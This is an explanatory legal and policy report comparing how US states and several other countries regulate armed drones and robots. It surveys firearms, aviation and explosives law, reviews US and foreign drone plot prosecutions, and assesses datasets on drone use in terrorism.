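The weaponized drone bill approved by the House would let police use armed robots to dispose of explosives, and to destroy property when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This is narrower than the exception for "imminent threats" reported in Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). Police could use an armed robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but the exception doesn't mention using force against the hostage-taker. The training provision also seems to contain a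 drafting error. It covers training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training provision itself, and bomb disposal is in clause (i).

The robotics industry largely supports the bill. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other manufacturers pledged in 2022 not to weaponize their robots, and in July 2025 Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for the Senate version, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The companies also have a commercial interest in the bill, since a video of someone else's armed robot dog could frighten their customers. A similar California bill passed both chambers unanimously in 2024, Mintz reports, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted potentially beneficial uses of robots by police.

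The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's statement *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). In July the bill was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means. The Senate's own version had been in the same committee since September 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

Formal sessions were due to end on July 31. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reported that new rules allow later formal sessions for bills in conference committees, which reconcile House and Senate versions. H.5444 could not reach a conference committee until the Senate passed its own version. It could still pass in an informal session, but a single member can block a bill there.

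Massachusetts bill H.5444 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. EFF's Guariglia wrote on November 30 that no US laws protected residents from armed police robots, which suggests the bill had not been enacted by then. If the state Senate doesn't act, the bill will expire with the current legislature in early January 2027.

### The same handgun on a drone and on a ground robot

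Suppose a landowner in rural Wisconsin has a clean record and a lawfully bought handgun. The owner mounts the gun on a small drone, flies it a few feet above an empty field and fires one shot into an earth bank by remote control. The next day the owner moves the gun to a wheeled robot and does the same thing from the same spot. Nobody is nearby on either day.

| Rule | Gun on the drone | Gun on the ground robot |
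|---|---|---|
| Section 363 | Violated, unless the FAA gave authorization | Doesn't apply |
| FAA flight rules | Apply | Don't apply |
| Wisconsin's ban on weaponized drones | Violated, up to six years in prison | Doesn't apply |
| Federal limits on who may possess a gun | Apply, but not violated | The same |
| Federal machinegun ban | Probably not violated by one shot per command | The same |
| State and local rules on firing guns | Apply | Apply |
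| SAFER SKIES increase | Only if the owner commits a felony | Doesn't apply |
| Massachusetts bill, if Wisconsin had the same law | Violated, at least 18 months in custody | The same |

The drone flight is a state felony and could also bring a federal civil penalty. The robot's shot may well be legal, though it would still be subject to rules on shooting too close to houses or roads and to the law against recklessly endangering others. A prosecutor might also try a law against firing from a vehicle, although legislators wrote such laws with people in cars and trucks in mind. A robot that fired by itself when a sensor detected movement would resemble a spring gun (a gun rigged to shoot intruders), which some states ban.

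There are some good reasons to treat drones more strictly than ground robots. A drone can cross a fence, fall on someone, or fire down from places a ground robot can't reach. But a ground robot can carry a heavier weapon and wait much longer without draining its battery, and a child can pick up a loaded gun from an unattended robot at least as easily as from a drone. The danger to crewed aircraft justifies special rules for drones, but it is not a reason to leave ground robots without any equivalent rule.

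If the owner deliberately shot a neighbor with either machine, Wisconsin could charge murder or attempted murder. The choice of machine would matter mainly as evidence of planning.

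## How other countries treat an armed civilian drone

Great Britain bans almost all handguns. If Austin Haughwout, who was 18, had filmed his "flying gun" in England, he would have committed a crime just by having the handgun, and the police would not have needed a law about drones. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and the minimum for an adult is five years unless the court finds exceptional circumstances. The video would have helped prove that he had the gun.

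The law is broadly similar in Germany, Australia and Japan. None of the four countries appears to have a separate crime of arming a drone. They license guns and explosives strictly and regulate drones as aircraft. If a weapon is already illegal, it isn't obvious what a separate ban on attaching it to a drone would add.

### Getting the drone and getting the weapon

An adult in any of these countries can buy a camera drone about as easily as an American can. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/945 sets the product standards and sorts drones into labeled classes by weight and features. Most classes above 250 grams must have remote identification and "geo-awareness", a function that alerts the pilot to restricted airspace. A pilot can ignore the alert and fly on, so Paterson and Khalil overstate the regulation when they write that it mandates geofencing. A home-built drone needs no class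 label, though a heavier one must stay well away from people.

In January 2026, Britain introduced its own class labels for drones and lowered the weight threshold for the pilot's theory test from 250 grams to 100. Japan requires registration of drones weighing 100 grams or more. None of these rules depends on what the owner might attach to the drone.

The strict controls apply to the weapon. Section 5 of the *Firearms Act 1968* makes it a crime in Great Britain to possess or acquire certain weapons without written authority from a government minister. These include machine guns, most self-loading rifles, rocket launchers, and most firearms with a barrel under 30 centimeters or a total length under 60 centimeters, which covers nearly every handgun. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to *Section 5 firearm offences*, a guide by the law firm JD Spicer. People can own other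 rifles and shotguns with a police certificate, and possessing one without a certificate carries a sentence of up to five years.

German hunters and sport shooters can get handgun licenses. Under Germany's Weapons Act, possessing a semiautomatic pistol without a license carries six months to five years in prison. Australia's states write most of its gun law, and New South Wales, the most populous state, sets a maximum of 14 years in prison for possessing an unlicensed pistol. Japan's Firearms and Swords Control Act allows almost no civilian to own a handgun. Illegal possession carries one to ten years in prison, with a minimum of three if the owner also has ammunition that fits the gun.

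Explosives law is just as strict. In Britain, someone who has an explosive in suspicious circumstances can face life in prison under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, unless they can show a lawful purpose. An 1884 Japanese law sets a prison term of six months to five years for people who have explosives and cannot prove that they meant no harm. The EU also restricts sales to the public of some chemicals that can be used to make explosives.

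Australia tightened its gun laws further after a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. New South Wales capped most license holders at four guns, and in January 2026 the federal government put forward the Attorney-General's Department's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism Bill 2026* (2026), which included a firearm buy-back scheme. The cap and the buy-back reduce the number of lawful guns that someone could mount on a machine, but legislators designed neither with drones in mind.

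### A mounted gun under licensing law

*Firearms*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, explains that a firearm is any barreled weapon that fires a missile with more than one joule of energy, or any prohibited weapon. The definition does not depend on who or what holds the weapon. A person can possess a gun by having it under their control, so the operator of an armed drone or ground robot would possess the gun on it. Possession is also a strict-liability offense. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew they had something, but not that they knew what it was.

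Section 5 bans any firearm "disguised as another object", so hiding an otherwise lawful small rifle inside the shell of a camera drone could make it a prohibited weapon. It also bans any weapon designed or adapted to discharge a "noxious liquid, gas or other thing", which the CPS applies to stun guns and CS gas. The irritant-spraying drones that an American company designed for schools would almost certainly be prohibited weapons in Britain.

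Britain could have the same dispute as the United States over whether a button or a piece of software counts as a trigger, because Section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 bans guns that can fire repeatedly "without repeated pressure on the trigger". But the answer matters much less in Britain, because a handgun is illegal there however many shots it fires per command. Britain has also banned bump stocks by name, so a British court would not have to decide, as the US Supreme Court did in *Garland v. Cargill*, whether a bump stock turns a rifle into a machine gun.

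Section 5 does not cover every gun, so a British farmer with a shotgun certificate could mount the shotgun on a drone without breaching that section. The Act does not forbid the mounting itself, although the police could revoke the certificate if they thought the farmer had become a danger to the public.

In some countries, the legal gap is wider for air pistols. In England and Wales, an adult can have one without a certificate if its power is below 6 foot-pounds and it doesn't use self-contained gas cartridges. In a garden in Kent, the pistol on the supposed squirrel-hunting drone might have been legal. Its owner would commit an offense by firing pellets beyond the garden without the neighbors' consent, or by breaking the flight rules. Germany lets adults buy low-powered air guns that carry an approval mark. New South Wales treats air guns as firearms and requires a license, and Japan requires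 a permit.

Licensing law also depends on how legislators define a gun. Japan's definition covered weapons that use gunpowder or compressed gas, but not coil guns, which accelerate a metal projectile with electromagnets. Parliament amended the law in 2024, and the ban on unlicensed coil guns took effect in March 2025. Before that, someone could have put one on a drone without breaking the gun law. An offense of arming a drone, with a broad definition of "weapon", would have closed this gap earlier, though a short amendment to the gun law eventually closed it too.

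### Rules for the flight

Article 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets the conditions for the "open" category, in which people can fly without asking for permission. The drone must stay within 120 meters of the ground, must not carry dangerous goods and must not drop "any material". Dangerous goods include explosives, flammable liquids, and toxic, corrosive or radioactive substances. The dangerous goods ban probably also covers a loaded handgun, because its cartridges contain propellant, but it less clearly covers a spring-powered air pistol, which uses none.

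The European ban on drops is stricter than the FAA's, which applies only if the drop creates a hazard. Bill Piedra's drone could drop a life preserver to a swimmer in Connecticut under the ordinary rules, but in Europe it would need an authorization in the "specific" category, which requires the operator to assess the risks in advance. If the cargo would put bystanders at high risk in an accident, the flight belongs in the "certified" category, and the authorities must certify both the drone and its operator. As in the United States, a defense lawyer could argue that a fired bullet is not "dropped".

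The regulation sets no penalties of its own. German authorities can impose administrative fines of up to €50,000 for serious breaches of drone rules.

Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU and attached criminal offenses to it. The Civil Aviation Authority's guide *The 2020 amendment to the Air Navigation Order 2016* (2020) describes the change. Article 265A of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* makes it an offense for an operator to allow a drone to fly outside the rules for all three categories. Separate rules apply to small tethered drones.

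As of November 2025, the Order's article on penalties provided only for a fine, with no upper limit in England and Wales. Parliament also approved new regulations on drone offenses in 2025, which may have changed some details.

Australia's rules resemble the American ones more than the European ones. The Civil Aviation Safety Regulations forbid dropping or discharging anything from a drone in a way that creates a hazard to people, property or other aircraft. The maximum fine is 50 penalty units, or A$16,500 at the 2025 rate. Because the rule covers "discharging", it is easier to apply to a bullet than the FAA's rule is, but a shot into an earth bank on an empty farm might still create no hazard.

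Japan's Civil Aeronautics Act requires approval before a drone carries dangerous goods or drops anything. The maximum fine for flying without approval is ¥500,000, roughly $3,000. A separate law prohibits most drone flights within about 300 meters of listed sites such as parliament, the prime minister's office and nuclear plants. Violating it can bring a year in prison, whether or not the drone is armed.

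England and Germany allow higher fines for breaking the cargo or drop rules alone than the $31,207 maximum under Section 363. Australia's maximum is lower than that figure, and Japan's is about a tenth of it. The long prison terms in these countries come mainly from their gun and explosives laws.

### Improvised payloads and ramming

Those laws are less useful when the drone carries something other than a gun or a bomb. In April 2015 officials found a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. The pilot said it was a protest against nuclear power, and a court convicted him of obstructing official business. Japan had no general rules for drones at the time and introduced them later that year.

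British law on noxious substances has a similar weakness. In *R v Formosa* (1990), the Court of Appeal held that an ordinary washing-up liquid bottle filled with acid was not a prohibited weapon, because nobody had altered the bottle and so it had not been "adapted". By that reasoning, an unmodified farm-spraying drone might not become a prohibited weapon merely because its owner filled it with something harmful. Prosecutors would have to use other offenses, such as having a corrosive substance in a public place, which carries up to four years in prison.

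A drone can cause harm by ramming, without carrying a payload. *The Air Navigation Order 2016, Part 10* (2016) forbids recklessly or negligently endangering a crewed aircraft, and a separate article forbids letting any aircraft endanger people or property. *Schedule 13 Penalties* places endangering an aircraft in the Order's most serious class of offence, which carries up to five years in prison under article 265 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016*. If a pilot deliberately flies a drone into a person, ordinary assault law applies. In Germany the drone could count as a dangerous tool, which would raise the maximum sentence for causing bodily harm from five years to ten.

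All four countries can punish a completed attack severely. It is harder to prosecute someone when police find the drone before an attack, but Britain and Germany have some general offenses that can help. Under the UK's Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person who has anything in their control that they intend to use to damage someone else's property can be imprisoned for up to ten years. This could include an unarmed drone in a garage. German law punishes people who obtain the special equipment required for an explosives attack in preparation for one, and a modified drone might qualify.

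Terrorism laws go further. Paterson and Khalil mention a student who built a "kamikaze" drone for Islamic State. In 2023 a British jury convicted the student of preparing terrorist acts, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Australia's federal Criminal Code sets a maximum of 15 years for knowingly possessing a thing connected with preparation for a terrorist act, and that thing could be an unarmed drone.

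Each of these offenses requires proof of a purpose. If an owner has a drone with a release mechanism, an innocent-looking load and no incriminating messages, the police may have no crime to investigate. Thousands of people who use such mechanisms for fishing or rescue work are in the same position.

### Files for printing guns, and files for printing drones

Paterson and Khalil want governments to restrict designs for some 3D-printed drone parts, and they cite British and Australian laws on gun files as a precedent. The two countries' laws differ from each other more than that comparison suggests.

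New South Wales has a stricter law, which since 2015 has made it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or electronic milling machine without legal authority. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, the same as for possessing an unlicensed pistol, and prosecutors need not prove that the defendant planned to print anything. The state's Weapons Prohibition Act has a parallel offense for blueprints of other prohibited weapons, including bombs, missiles and flamethrowers.

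Britain acted later. In January 2025 the Labour MP Preet Kaur Gill pointed out that people could still legally possess and share files for printing guns, and welcomed a government bill to change this. Gill argued in the BBC's *Fears over 'step by step guide' to 3D printed gun* that easily shared templates could undermine Britain's gun controls. In Parallel Parliament's *Firearms* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones confirmed that the law treats a printed gun like any other. Jones also said that official crime statistics do not count offenses with printed guns separately, which makes it hard to say how often people use them. There were 5,053 firearms offenses of all kinds in the year to June 2025, 16 percent fewer than the year before.

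The resulting offense is part of the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025, a law mostly about migration. The Home Office's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2026), an assessment of the Act's effects, lists gun templates alongside pill presses and hidden compartments in vehicles. Possessing, making, importing or supplying a template is an offense only in circumstances that create a reasonable suspicion that it will be used in a serious crime. The maximum sentence is five years.

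A defendant can argue that they neither intended nor suspected such a use. They need only produce enough evidence to raise this defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A hobbyist who has a gun file out of curiosity is therefore much better protected in London than in Sydney.

The template offense did not take effect when the Act passed in December 2025. TSO's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2026* (2026) appeared the following June, but it is unclear whether the regulations brought the offense into force.

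Neither law covers ordinary drone parts. The British law applies to files that can help print "any part of a firearm", and a propeller guard or camera bracket is not part of a firearm. A bracket for holding a gun probably isn't either, because the gun works without it.

A drone designed specifically as a weapon may be an exception. British law counts every prohibited weapon as a firearm, including weapons that spray noxious substances. If someone designed a drone to spray people with an irritant, prosecutors could argue that the whole machine was a prohibited weapon and that a file for any of its parts was a firearm template. In New South Wales, they could make a similar argument by classing a drone designed to explode on impact as a missile. No court appears to have considered either argument, and both would fail for a general-purpose frame that thousands of hobbyists also print.

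The British government could extend the offense to drone files without a new Act. The Home Secretary can add an article to the list if there is a significant risk that people will use it in serious crime. The Home Secretary must first consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the addition. The requirement of suspicious circumstances would then apply to drone files. That makes the British law a better model for Paterson and Khalil's proposal than the Australian one, since innocent uses are far more common for drone parts than for gun parts.

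Japan and Germany focus on what people publish. Since July 2024, two years after a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun, it has been a crime in Japan to publicly incite others to possess guns illegally, for instance by posting videos on how to make them. The maximum penalty is one year in prison or a ¥300,000 fine. Germany's Weapons Act forbids instructing others in how to make firebombs and improvised explosive devices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. A drone design with no reference to weapons would fall outside both laws.

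### What a separate offense would add

The American example that best supported a new crime was a drone in a garage with a lawful handgun mounted on it. It mostly doesn't support one in Britain or Japan, where the police could arrest the owner for having the handgun, even if it were in a drawer. The maximum sentence for that is ten years in both countries, the same as the Justice Department proposed for arming a drone, and 14 years in New South Wales. An additional drone offense would therefore do little more to deter a person who has an unlicensed gun or a bomb.

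Gun laws in these countries apply no matter what machine carries the weapon, so they also avoid an inconsistency in American law, under which putting a handgun on a drone is a crime but putting the same handgun on a wheeled robot may be legal.

A separate offense would matter for lawful weapons, such as the farmer's shotgun, the German sport shooter's pistol, or the air pistol in Kent. At present the owner might face only an aviation fine for flying one of these on a drone, and perhaps no penalty for driving it around a field on a robot. This gap is narrow, and a ten-year felony seems disproportionate. A short rule against mounting any firearm on a remotely operated machine without permission would be enough, or the police could add that restriction to the gun license.

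The case for an arming offense is weaker for improvised payloads, because legislators would have to define a weapon by what it could do, as Section 363 does, and would then need exceptions for farmers, firefighters and rescue teams. The offense would not cover ramming, since the attacker attaches nothing to the drone.

The table gives the main rule at each stage and the maximum penalty for an individual. The penalties under "arming" are for having an unlicensed handgun, since none of these places separately punishes mounting one on a drone.

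| Place | Acquiring a drone | Arming | Operating: breaking cargo or drop rules | Harming: murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | No license; registration from 100 grams with a camera | 10 years, Firearms Act 1968 | Unlimited fine, Air Navigation Order 2016 | Life |
| Germany | No license; registration from 250 grams, or with a camera unless it is a toy | 5 years, Weapons Act | €50,000, Aviation Act | Life |
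| New South Wales | No license; registration for work use | 14 years, Firearms Act 1996 | A$16,500 at the 2025 rate, Civil Aviation Safety Regulations 1998 | Life |
| Japan | No license; registration from 100 grams | 10 years, or more with matching ammunition, Firearms and Swords Control Act | ¥500,000, Civil Aeronautics Act | Death |

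## What the record of incidents and prosecutions shows

In September 2020 a federal court in Pennsylvania sentenced a man to five years in prison and three years of supervised release. He had dropped explosive devices from a drone to terrorize a former girlfriend, according to Hardee and Torphy, who cited the case to the Senate as one of several examples of armed drones in the United States. Unlike in most of their other examples, the drone flew and dropped its weapons. In the better-known cases, police made arrests before anyone launched an armed drone.

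### The main American cases

The earliest case is from 2011, when the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who planned to fly three drones loaded with explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol in support of al-Qaeda. In a sting operation, undercover FBI employees posed as members of al-Qaeda, supplied the explosives and kept control of them. Hardee and Torphy call the case an "attempt to fly a weaponized drone into the U.S. Capitol", which could wrongly suggest that an aircraft took off. Ferdaus pleaded guilty in 2012 to attempting to destroy a federal building with explosives and attempting to support terrorists, and received 17 years in prison.

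Edward Kelley of Maryville, Tennessee, planned to attack the FBI's Knoxville office with car bombs and with incendiary devices attached to drones. He wanted revenge on law enforcement for an earlier arrest. Agents arrested him in December 2022. A jury convicted him in November 2024 of conspiring to murder federal employees, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

The same month Kelley was convicted, the Justice Department charged Skyler Philippi, also from Tennessee, over the plan to blow up a Nashville electrical substation. Prosecutors alleged that Philippi had studied earlier attacks on the power grid and concluded that gunfire would do too little damage. Here too, undercover FBI employees supplied what he believed were explosives. Philippi pleaded guilty in September 2025, according to *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026). It is unclear whether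 he has been sentenced.

The largest case is still unproven. On July 9, 2026, a federal grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted eight men over an alleged plan to attack a cage-fighting show that the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) held on the White House lawn on June 14. Prosecutors say the men meant to use drones as a diversion while snipers shot at the fleeing crowd, according to ABC News' *Total of 8 suspects now indicted in alleged plot* (2026). The alleged targets included President Donald Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk. One defendant told investigators that the drones would carry explosives, according to an affidavit described in ABC News' *2 of 8 men charged in thwarted attack on UFC cage-fighting show* (2026).

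According to the indictment, the plot began in May, when the group started collecting money, guns, body armor, explosives and drones. Law enforcement learned of a possible threat on June 10, and a mother's phone calls to police helped uncover the plot. It is unclear from court records how close the men came to being able to attack, according to AP's *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (2026). The federal prosecutor in Ohio thought it "pretty likely" that at least one of them would have driven to Washington to do something, but a lawyer for one defendant cited his client's "naivety, lack of sophistication, and judgment" in a statement quoted in AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026).

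Two of the eight pleaded not guilty on July 16, and the judge set trial for September 14. It is unclear whether the trial began then, and no outlet appears to have reported a verdict by early December.

| Case | Did an armed drone fly? | Main charges | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol and Pentagon, 2011 | No, FBI sting | Attempting to destroy a federal building with explosives; attempting to support terrorists | Guilty plea, 17 years |
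| Pennsylvania, sentenced 2020 | Yes | Unlawful possession of firearms and explosives; flying an unregistered drone | Convicted, 5 years |
| Knoxville FBI office, arrest 2022 | No | Conspiracy to murder federal employees | Convicted by a jury, life |
| Nashville substation, 2024 | No, FBI sting | Attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction; attempting to destroy an energy facility | Guilty plea, sentence unclear |
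| White House UFC event, 2026 | No | Conspiracy to support terrorists; conspiracy to murder | Indicted, two not-guilty pleas |

### The charges prosecutors used

Federal criminal law has no offense written for armed drones, so prosecutors charged none in these five cases. Section 363 was in force by the time the Pennsylvania man was sentenced, but it provides only for a civil penalty, and he does not appear to have paid one. His one aviation charge was for flying an unregistered drone, under a law that covers unregistered aircraft of every kind. Prosecutors have also used registration charges against smugglers. A man who tried to drop contraband into a federal prison in Beaumont, Texas, in 2022 pleaded guilty to felony registration violations and spent eight months in prison.

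Prosecutors use airspace rules mostly against people who fly unarmed drones. A man who flew a camera drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California in 2024 pleaded guilty to violating national defense airspace and was sentenced to nearly four months in custody. Prosecutors brought a similar charge against a Boston man whose drone flew near the finish line of the city's 2024 marathon.

The sentence increase in the SAFER SKIES Act was already in force when the alleged UFC plot began in May, so it could apply to the eight men, but only if a defendant operated a drone, and the public accounts of the indictment don't mention a flight. The increase would also make little difference, because it could raise the maximum for supporting terrorists from 15 years to 20, while the murder conspiracy charge already carries up to life in prison.

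These cases give only limited support to the Justice Department's complaint that existing law is inadequate. Kelley is serving life in prison, so a new drone offense could not have lengthened his sentence. The Pennsylvania case supports the Department better, because the defendant dropped explosives but received a much shorter sentence than Ferdaus, whose drones never took off. Under the Department's 2022 draft, the Pennsylvania defendant could have faced at least ten years for the drone offense alone. But even in his case, existing federal explosives law let police step in before anyone was hurt.

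The hardest case for existing law is an ordinary handgun on a drone, and this list includes no such case. Its absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because federal prosecutors can't bring criminal charges for something that is only a civil violation. An owner who mounted a lawful gun on a drone and hurt nobody would therefore rarely appear in a criminal case. The known examples are ones that hobbyists publicized themselves. Dass mentions an American who fired a .45-caliber handgun from a remote-controlled helicopter in 2008, seven years before the Connecticut teenager's video.

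Hardee and Torphy refer to completed state prosecutions in California and Georgia since 2020, and to one that Maine brought in October 2024. Maine officials alleged that a man had made bombs and dropped some of them from drones. If the allegation is true, this would be another case in which armed drones flew.

None of these cases involved a death from an armed drone. The deaths that Hardee and Torphy connect with civilian drones came from drugs. Federal inmates have died from overdoses of narcotics smuggled in by drone. In Los Angeles, prosecutors alleged in 2024 that a man had used a drone to deliver fentanyl and other drugs to buyers, one of whom died. Drones have also delivered weapons that inmates used to assault staff and other prisoners. A law against arming drones would not cover the drug deliveries, but a ban on carrying contraband would.

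### Arrests in Belgium and Australia

In October 2025 Belgian authorities said they had uncovered a plot against Prime Minister Bart De Wever and other politicians. Prosecutors described it as jihadist and said the suspects meant to use a drone to deliver a "load". Dass reports that the suspects had used a 3D printer to make parts for the attack. They included a 23-year-old cybersecurity student and an 18-year-old student of defense and security. The authorities were investigating attempted murder of a terrorist nature, a general charge. It is unclear whether the case has reached trial.

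A month later, counterterrorism police in Queensland, Australia, arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material, homemade guns and one bomb mounted on a drone. Paterson and Khalil write in one passage that the seven were arrested in connection with "a plot to use an explosive-laden drone", but in another they say only that the seven possessed these items. A bomb on a drone is strong evidence of a dangerous hobby or a crime, but it doesn't by itself identify a target or a date for a plot. It is also unclear what charges the seven faced and whether any court has convicted them.

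The British student whom a jury convicted in 2023 had built a prototype drone that he intended to send to Islamic State fighters in conflict zones. That was a serious terrorism offense, but not a plan for a drone attack in Britain.

The arrests in Belgium and Queensland do not seem to have required a drone law, because planning to kill a politician was already a crime in Belgium and possessing the explosives was already illegal in Queensland.

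### Drones used for scouting

Some of the most serious attacks on record involved a drone that carried only a camera. Brenton Tarrant flew one over his targets before murdering 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The gunman in one of the two 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump also used a drone for reconnaissance.

Dass reports a similar allegation from Michigan, where federal prosecutors charged a 19-year-old in May 2025 with planning a mass shooting at a military base on behalf of Islamic State. Court documents suggested he had used a small consumer drone to watch the entrances and incoming vehicles. In Indonesia, police who broke up a plot against the Pope in 2024 found a small drone among the weapons. Its exact role was unclear, but Dass thinks it was probably for surveillance.

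A ban on arming drones would not apply to any of these scouting flights, and an airspace fine is unlikely to deter someone preparing a massacre. The flights matter legally mainly as evidence, which can help a prosecutor show that a suspect had moved from talk to preparation.

Scouting flights also complicate counts of drone plots. Researchers who include every attack in which a drone played some part will get a larger number than those who include only armed drones, and the two numbers support different laws.

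### How researchers count the cases

Benda and Doctor (2025), in *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States*, built the best dataset for comparing drones with other ways of delivering a bomb. They searched press releases from the 94 federal court districts and then read the court records. A case had to meet four conditions to qualify:

- a named person or group was responsible
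- the documents clearly stated a terrorist motive
- the charge involved a credible plan to build or use an improvised bomb
- the target was in the United States

They found 110 cases between 2009 and 2024. In 71 of these, court documents showed how the bomber meant to deliver the device. Someone would have carried or placed it in person in 55 cases, and the bomber would have mailed it in three. Another three were plots to use an unmanned system, about 4 percent of the cases with a known method and just under 3 percent of all cases.

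Even those three cases may not all involve drones, because "unmanned system" also covers ground vehicles. Benda and Doctor don't say which cases they counted. The Capitol and Nashville plots appear to meet all four conditions. The third might be Kelley's plot or that of a 17-year-old in Arizona who allegedly planned to bomb the 2024 Phoenix Pride parade in support of Islamic State. Paterson and Khalil say the teenager intended to use a drone, but Benda and Doctor say he intended to use a remote-controlled car. If it was a car, a drone law would not apply, but the law on destructive devices still would.

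About 80 percent of the 110 cases ended when police or intelligence officers intervened. Roughly 9 percent failed for technical or operational reasons, and 11 percent succeeded. These figures cover cases that led to charges and leave out bombers who were never identified, so they probably overstate how often the authorities stop an attack.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization on extremism, covers more types of weapons over a shorter period. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, Zoschak and Keneally (2026) used news reports, court documents and monitoring of extremist groups to identify 74 incidents in 2025 (39 attacks and 35 plots) linked to extremism, online radicalization or a broader grievance. They counted an incident as an attack if the perpetrator used a weapon or tried to, and as a plot if it involved real preparation, such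 as obtaining weapons or watching a target.

Of the 74 incidents, 51 involved firearms, 17 explosives and six vehicle ramming. One incident, a plot, involved a drone. None of the 39 attacks used a drone as a weapon.

The single drone entry is the Michigan plot, which Zoschak and Keneally describe as a plan to use a drone to attack the base. According to the court documents that Dass cites, the drone was for scouting and the weapons were guns. Zoschak and Keneally also mention a Wisconsin teenager who murdered his parents in 2025 as part of a larger plot that included a drone attack on Trump, but they left the drone out of their table of weapons. So the right number of plots with an armed drone is probably still one, but it should be the Wisconsin plot instead of the Michigan one. Counting both would make the total two, and counting neither would make it zero.

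A third dataset covers drone adoption by armed groups, so it can't provide a number of attacks. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed recorded the characteristics of 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019 and tested which traits predicted drone adoption. Links to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Iranian sponsorship, involvement in the drug trade and a record of intensive attacks also mattered. A group can count as an adopter whether it uses drones to film propaganda or to drop bombs.

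| Dataset | What it counts | Period | Total | Involving drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benda and Doctor | Federal terrorism cases involving bombs, US | 2009–2024 | 110 | 3 plots with unmanned systems |
| Zoschak and Keneally | Attacks and plots, US | 2025 | 74 | 1 in the table of weapons, 2 in the text |
| Chávez and Swed | Armed groups, worldwide | 1995–2019 | 998 | Measures adoption by groups, not attacks |

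The finding about links between groups may help explain why drones are so rare in the American data. A group can learn from its allies, but most American plotters act alone or with a few friends and depend on what they can find online. Dass reports that Islamic State supporters have circulated drone manuals on encrypted platforms since April 2024. The advantage of belonging to a group may therefore be shrinking, though Dass concludes that most drone plots by lone actors have failed.

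### Has the number of plots risen sharply?

Paterson and Khalil wrote in March 2026 that the number of violent plots using drones had "increased sharply over the past five years". They support this with a list of cases but give no annual count. The list still allows a rough test of this claim, because it includes ten specific cases outside conventional battlefields since 2016. The table sorts them by how far the drone got.

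| What happened | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone launched a drone to attack | 2 | 1 |
| Someone used a drone for scouting | 1 | 1 |
| Police intervened before an armed flight | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 7 |

The earlier attacks were a failed attempt to kill Venezuela's president in 2018 and an incident at a Pennsylvania power substation in 2020. The later one was an attempt to kill Iraq's prime minister in 2021. The whole increase therefore comes from cases that police stopped, and one of those, the British student's, was not a plan for an attack in Britain.

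The increase from three to seven could easily be chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, each of the ten cases would have been equally likely to fall in either five-year period, and seven or more would fall in the later one about 17 percent of the time. This calculation also assumes that Paterson and Khalil were as likely to include an old case as a new one, but recent cases are easier to find.

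Their list omits several American cases. In the United States, two cases in 2016–2020 involved someone who used or allegedly planned to use an armed drone, the Pennsylvania man and the substation incident. There were five such cases in 2021–2025, in Knoxville, Nashville, Arizona, Maine and Wisconsin, if the Arizona teenager did intend to use a drone. If each case were equally likely to fall in either period, five or more of the seven would fall in the later one about 23 percent of the time. The UFC case would add one for 2026 if prosecutors prove it.

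There has probably been some increase, since both lists show one and drones have become cheaper and more common, but neither list is good evidence of a sharp increase. Part of any increase may also reflect a general rise in plots. Benda and Doctor found two terrorist bomb cases of all kinds in 2022 and 16 in 2024, the most in any year they studied. If bomb plots become more common, a few more of them will involve drones even if bombers are no more likely to use them.

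ISD's total also rose, from 58 incidents in 2024 to 74 in 2025, but Zoschak and Keneally warn that in January 2025 they introduced a better system for finding incidents. They think stricter definitions probably offset the effect of that change. Without a count that applies the same rules every year, nobody can say how quickly drone plots are increasing.

The American list has three cases in 2024, its worst year. Americans own about two million drones, based on the FAA's estimate of the recreational fleet and its count of commercial registrations, so the rate that year was fewer than two cases per million drones. Jay Stanley's claim that malicious flights are extremely rare looks right for armed drones, although smuggling is clearly much more common.

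### What armed groups have done in wars

Researchers do have annual counts of drone attacks in war zones. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) identified 1,122 attacks with armed drones by violent groups between 2006 and 2023, using news alerts, existing databases and social media. More than 91 percent took place in the Middle East and North Africa. The Houthis in Yemen carried out 431 and Islamic State 257.

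The totals rose and fell with particular wars. After Hezbollah sent three armed drones toward Israel in 2006, Haugstvedt found no further attack until 2014. Attacks peaked in 2017, when Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa, and reached a higher peak in 2023. A single campaign can produce most of a year's attacks, so trends drawn from a few years of data call for caution.

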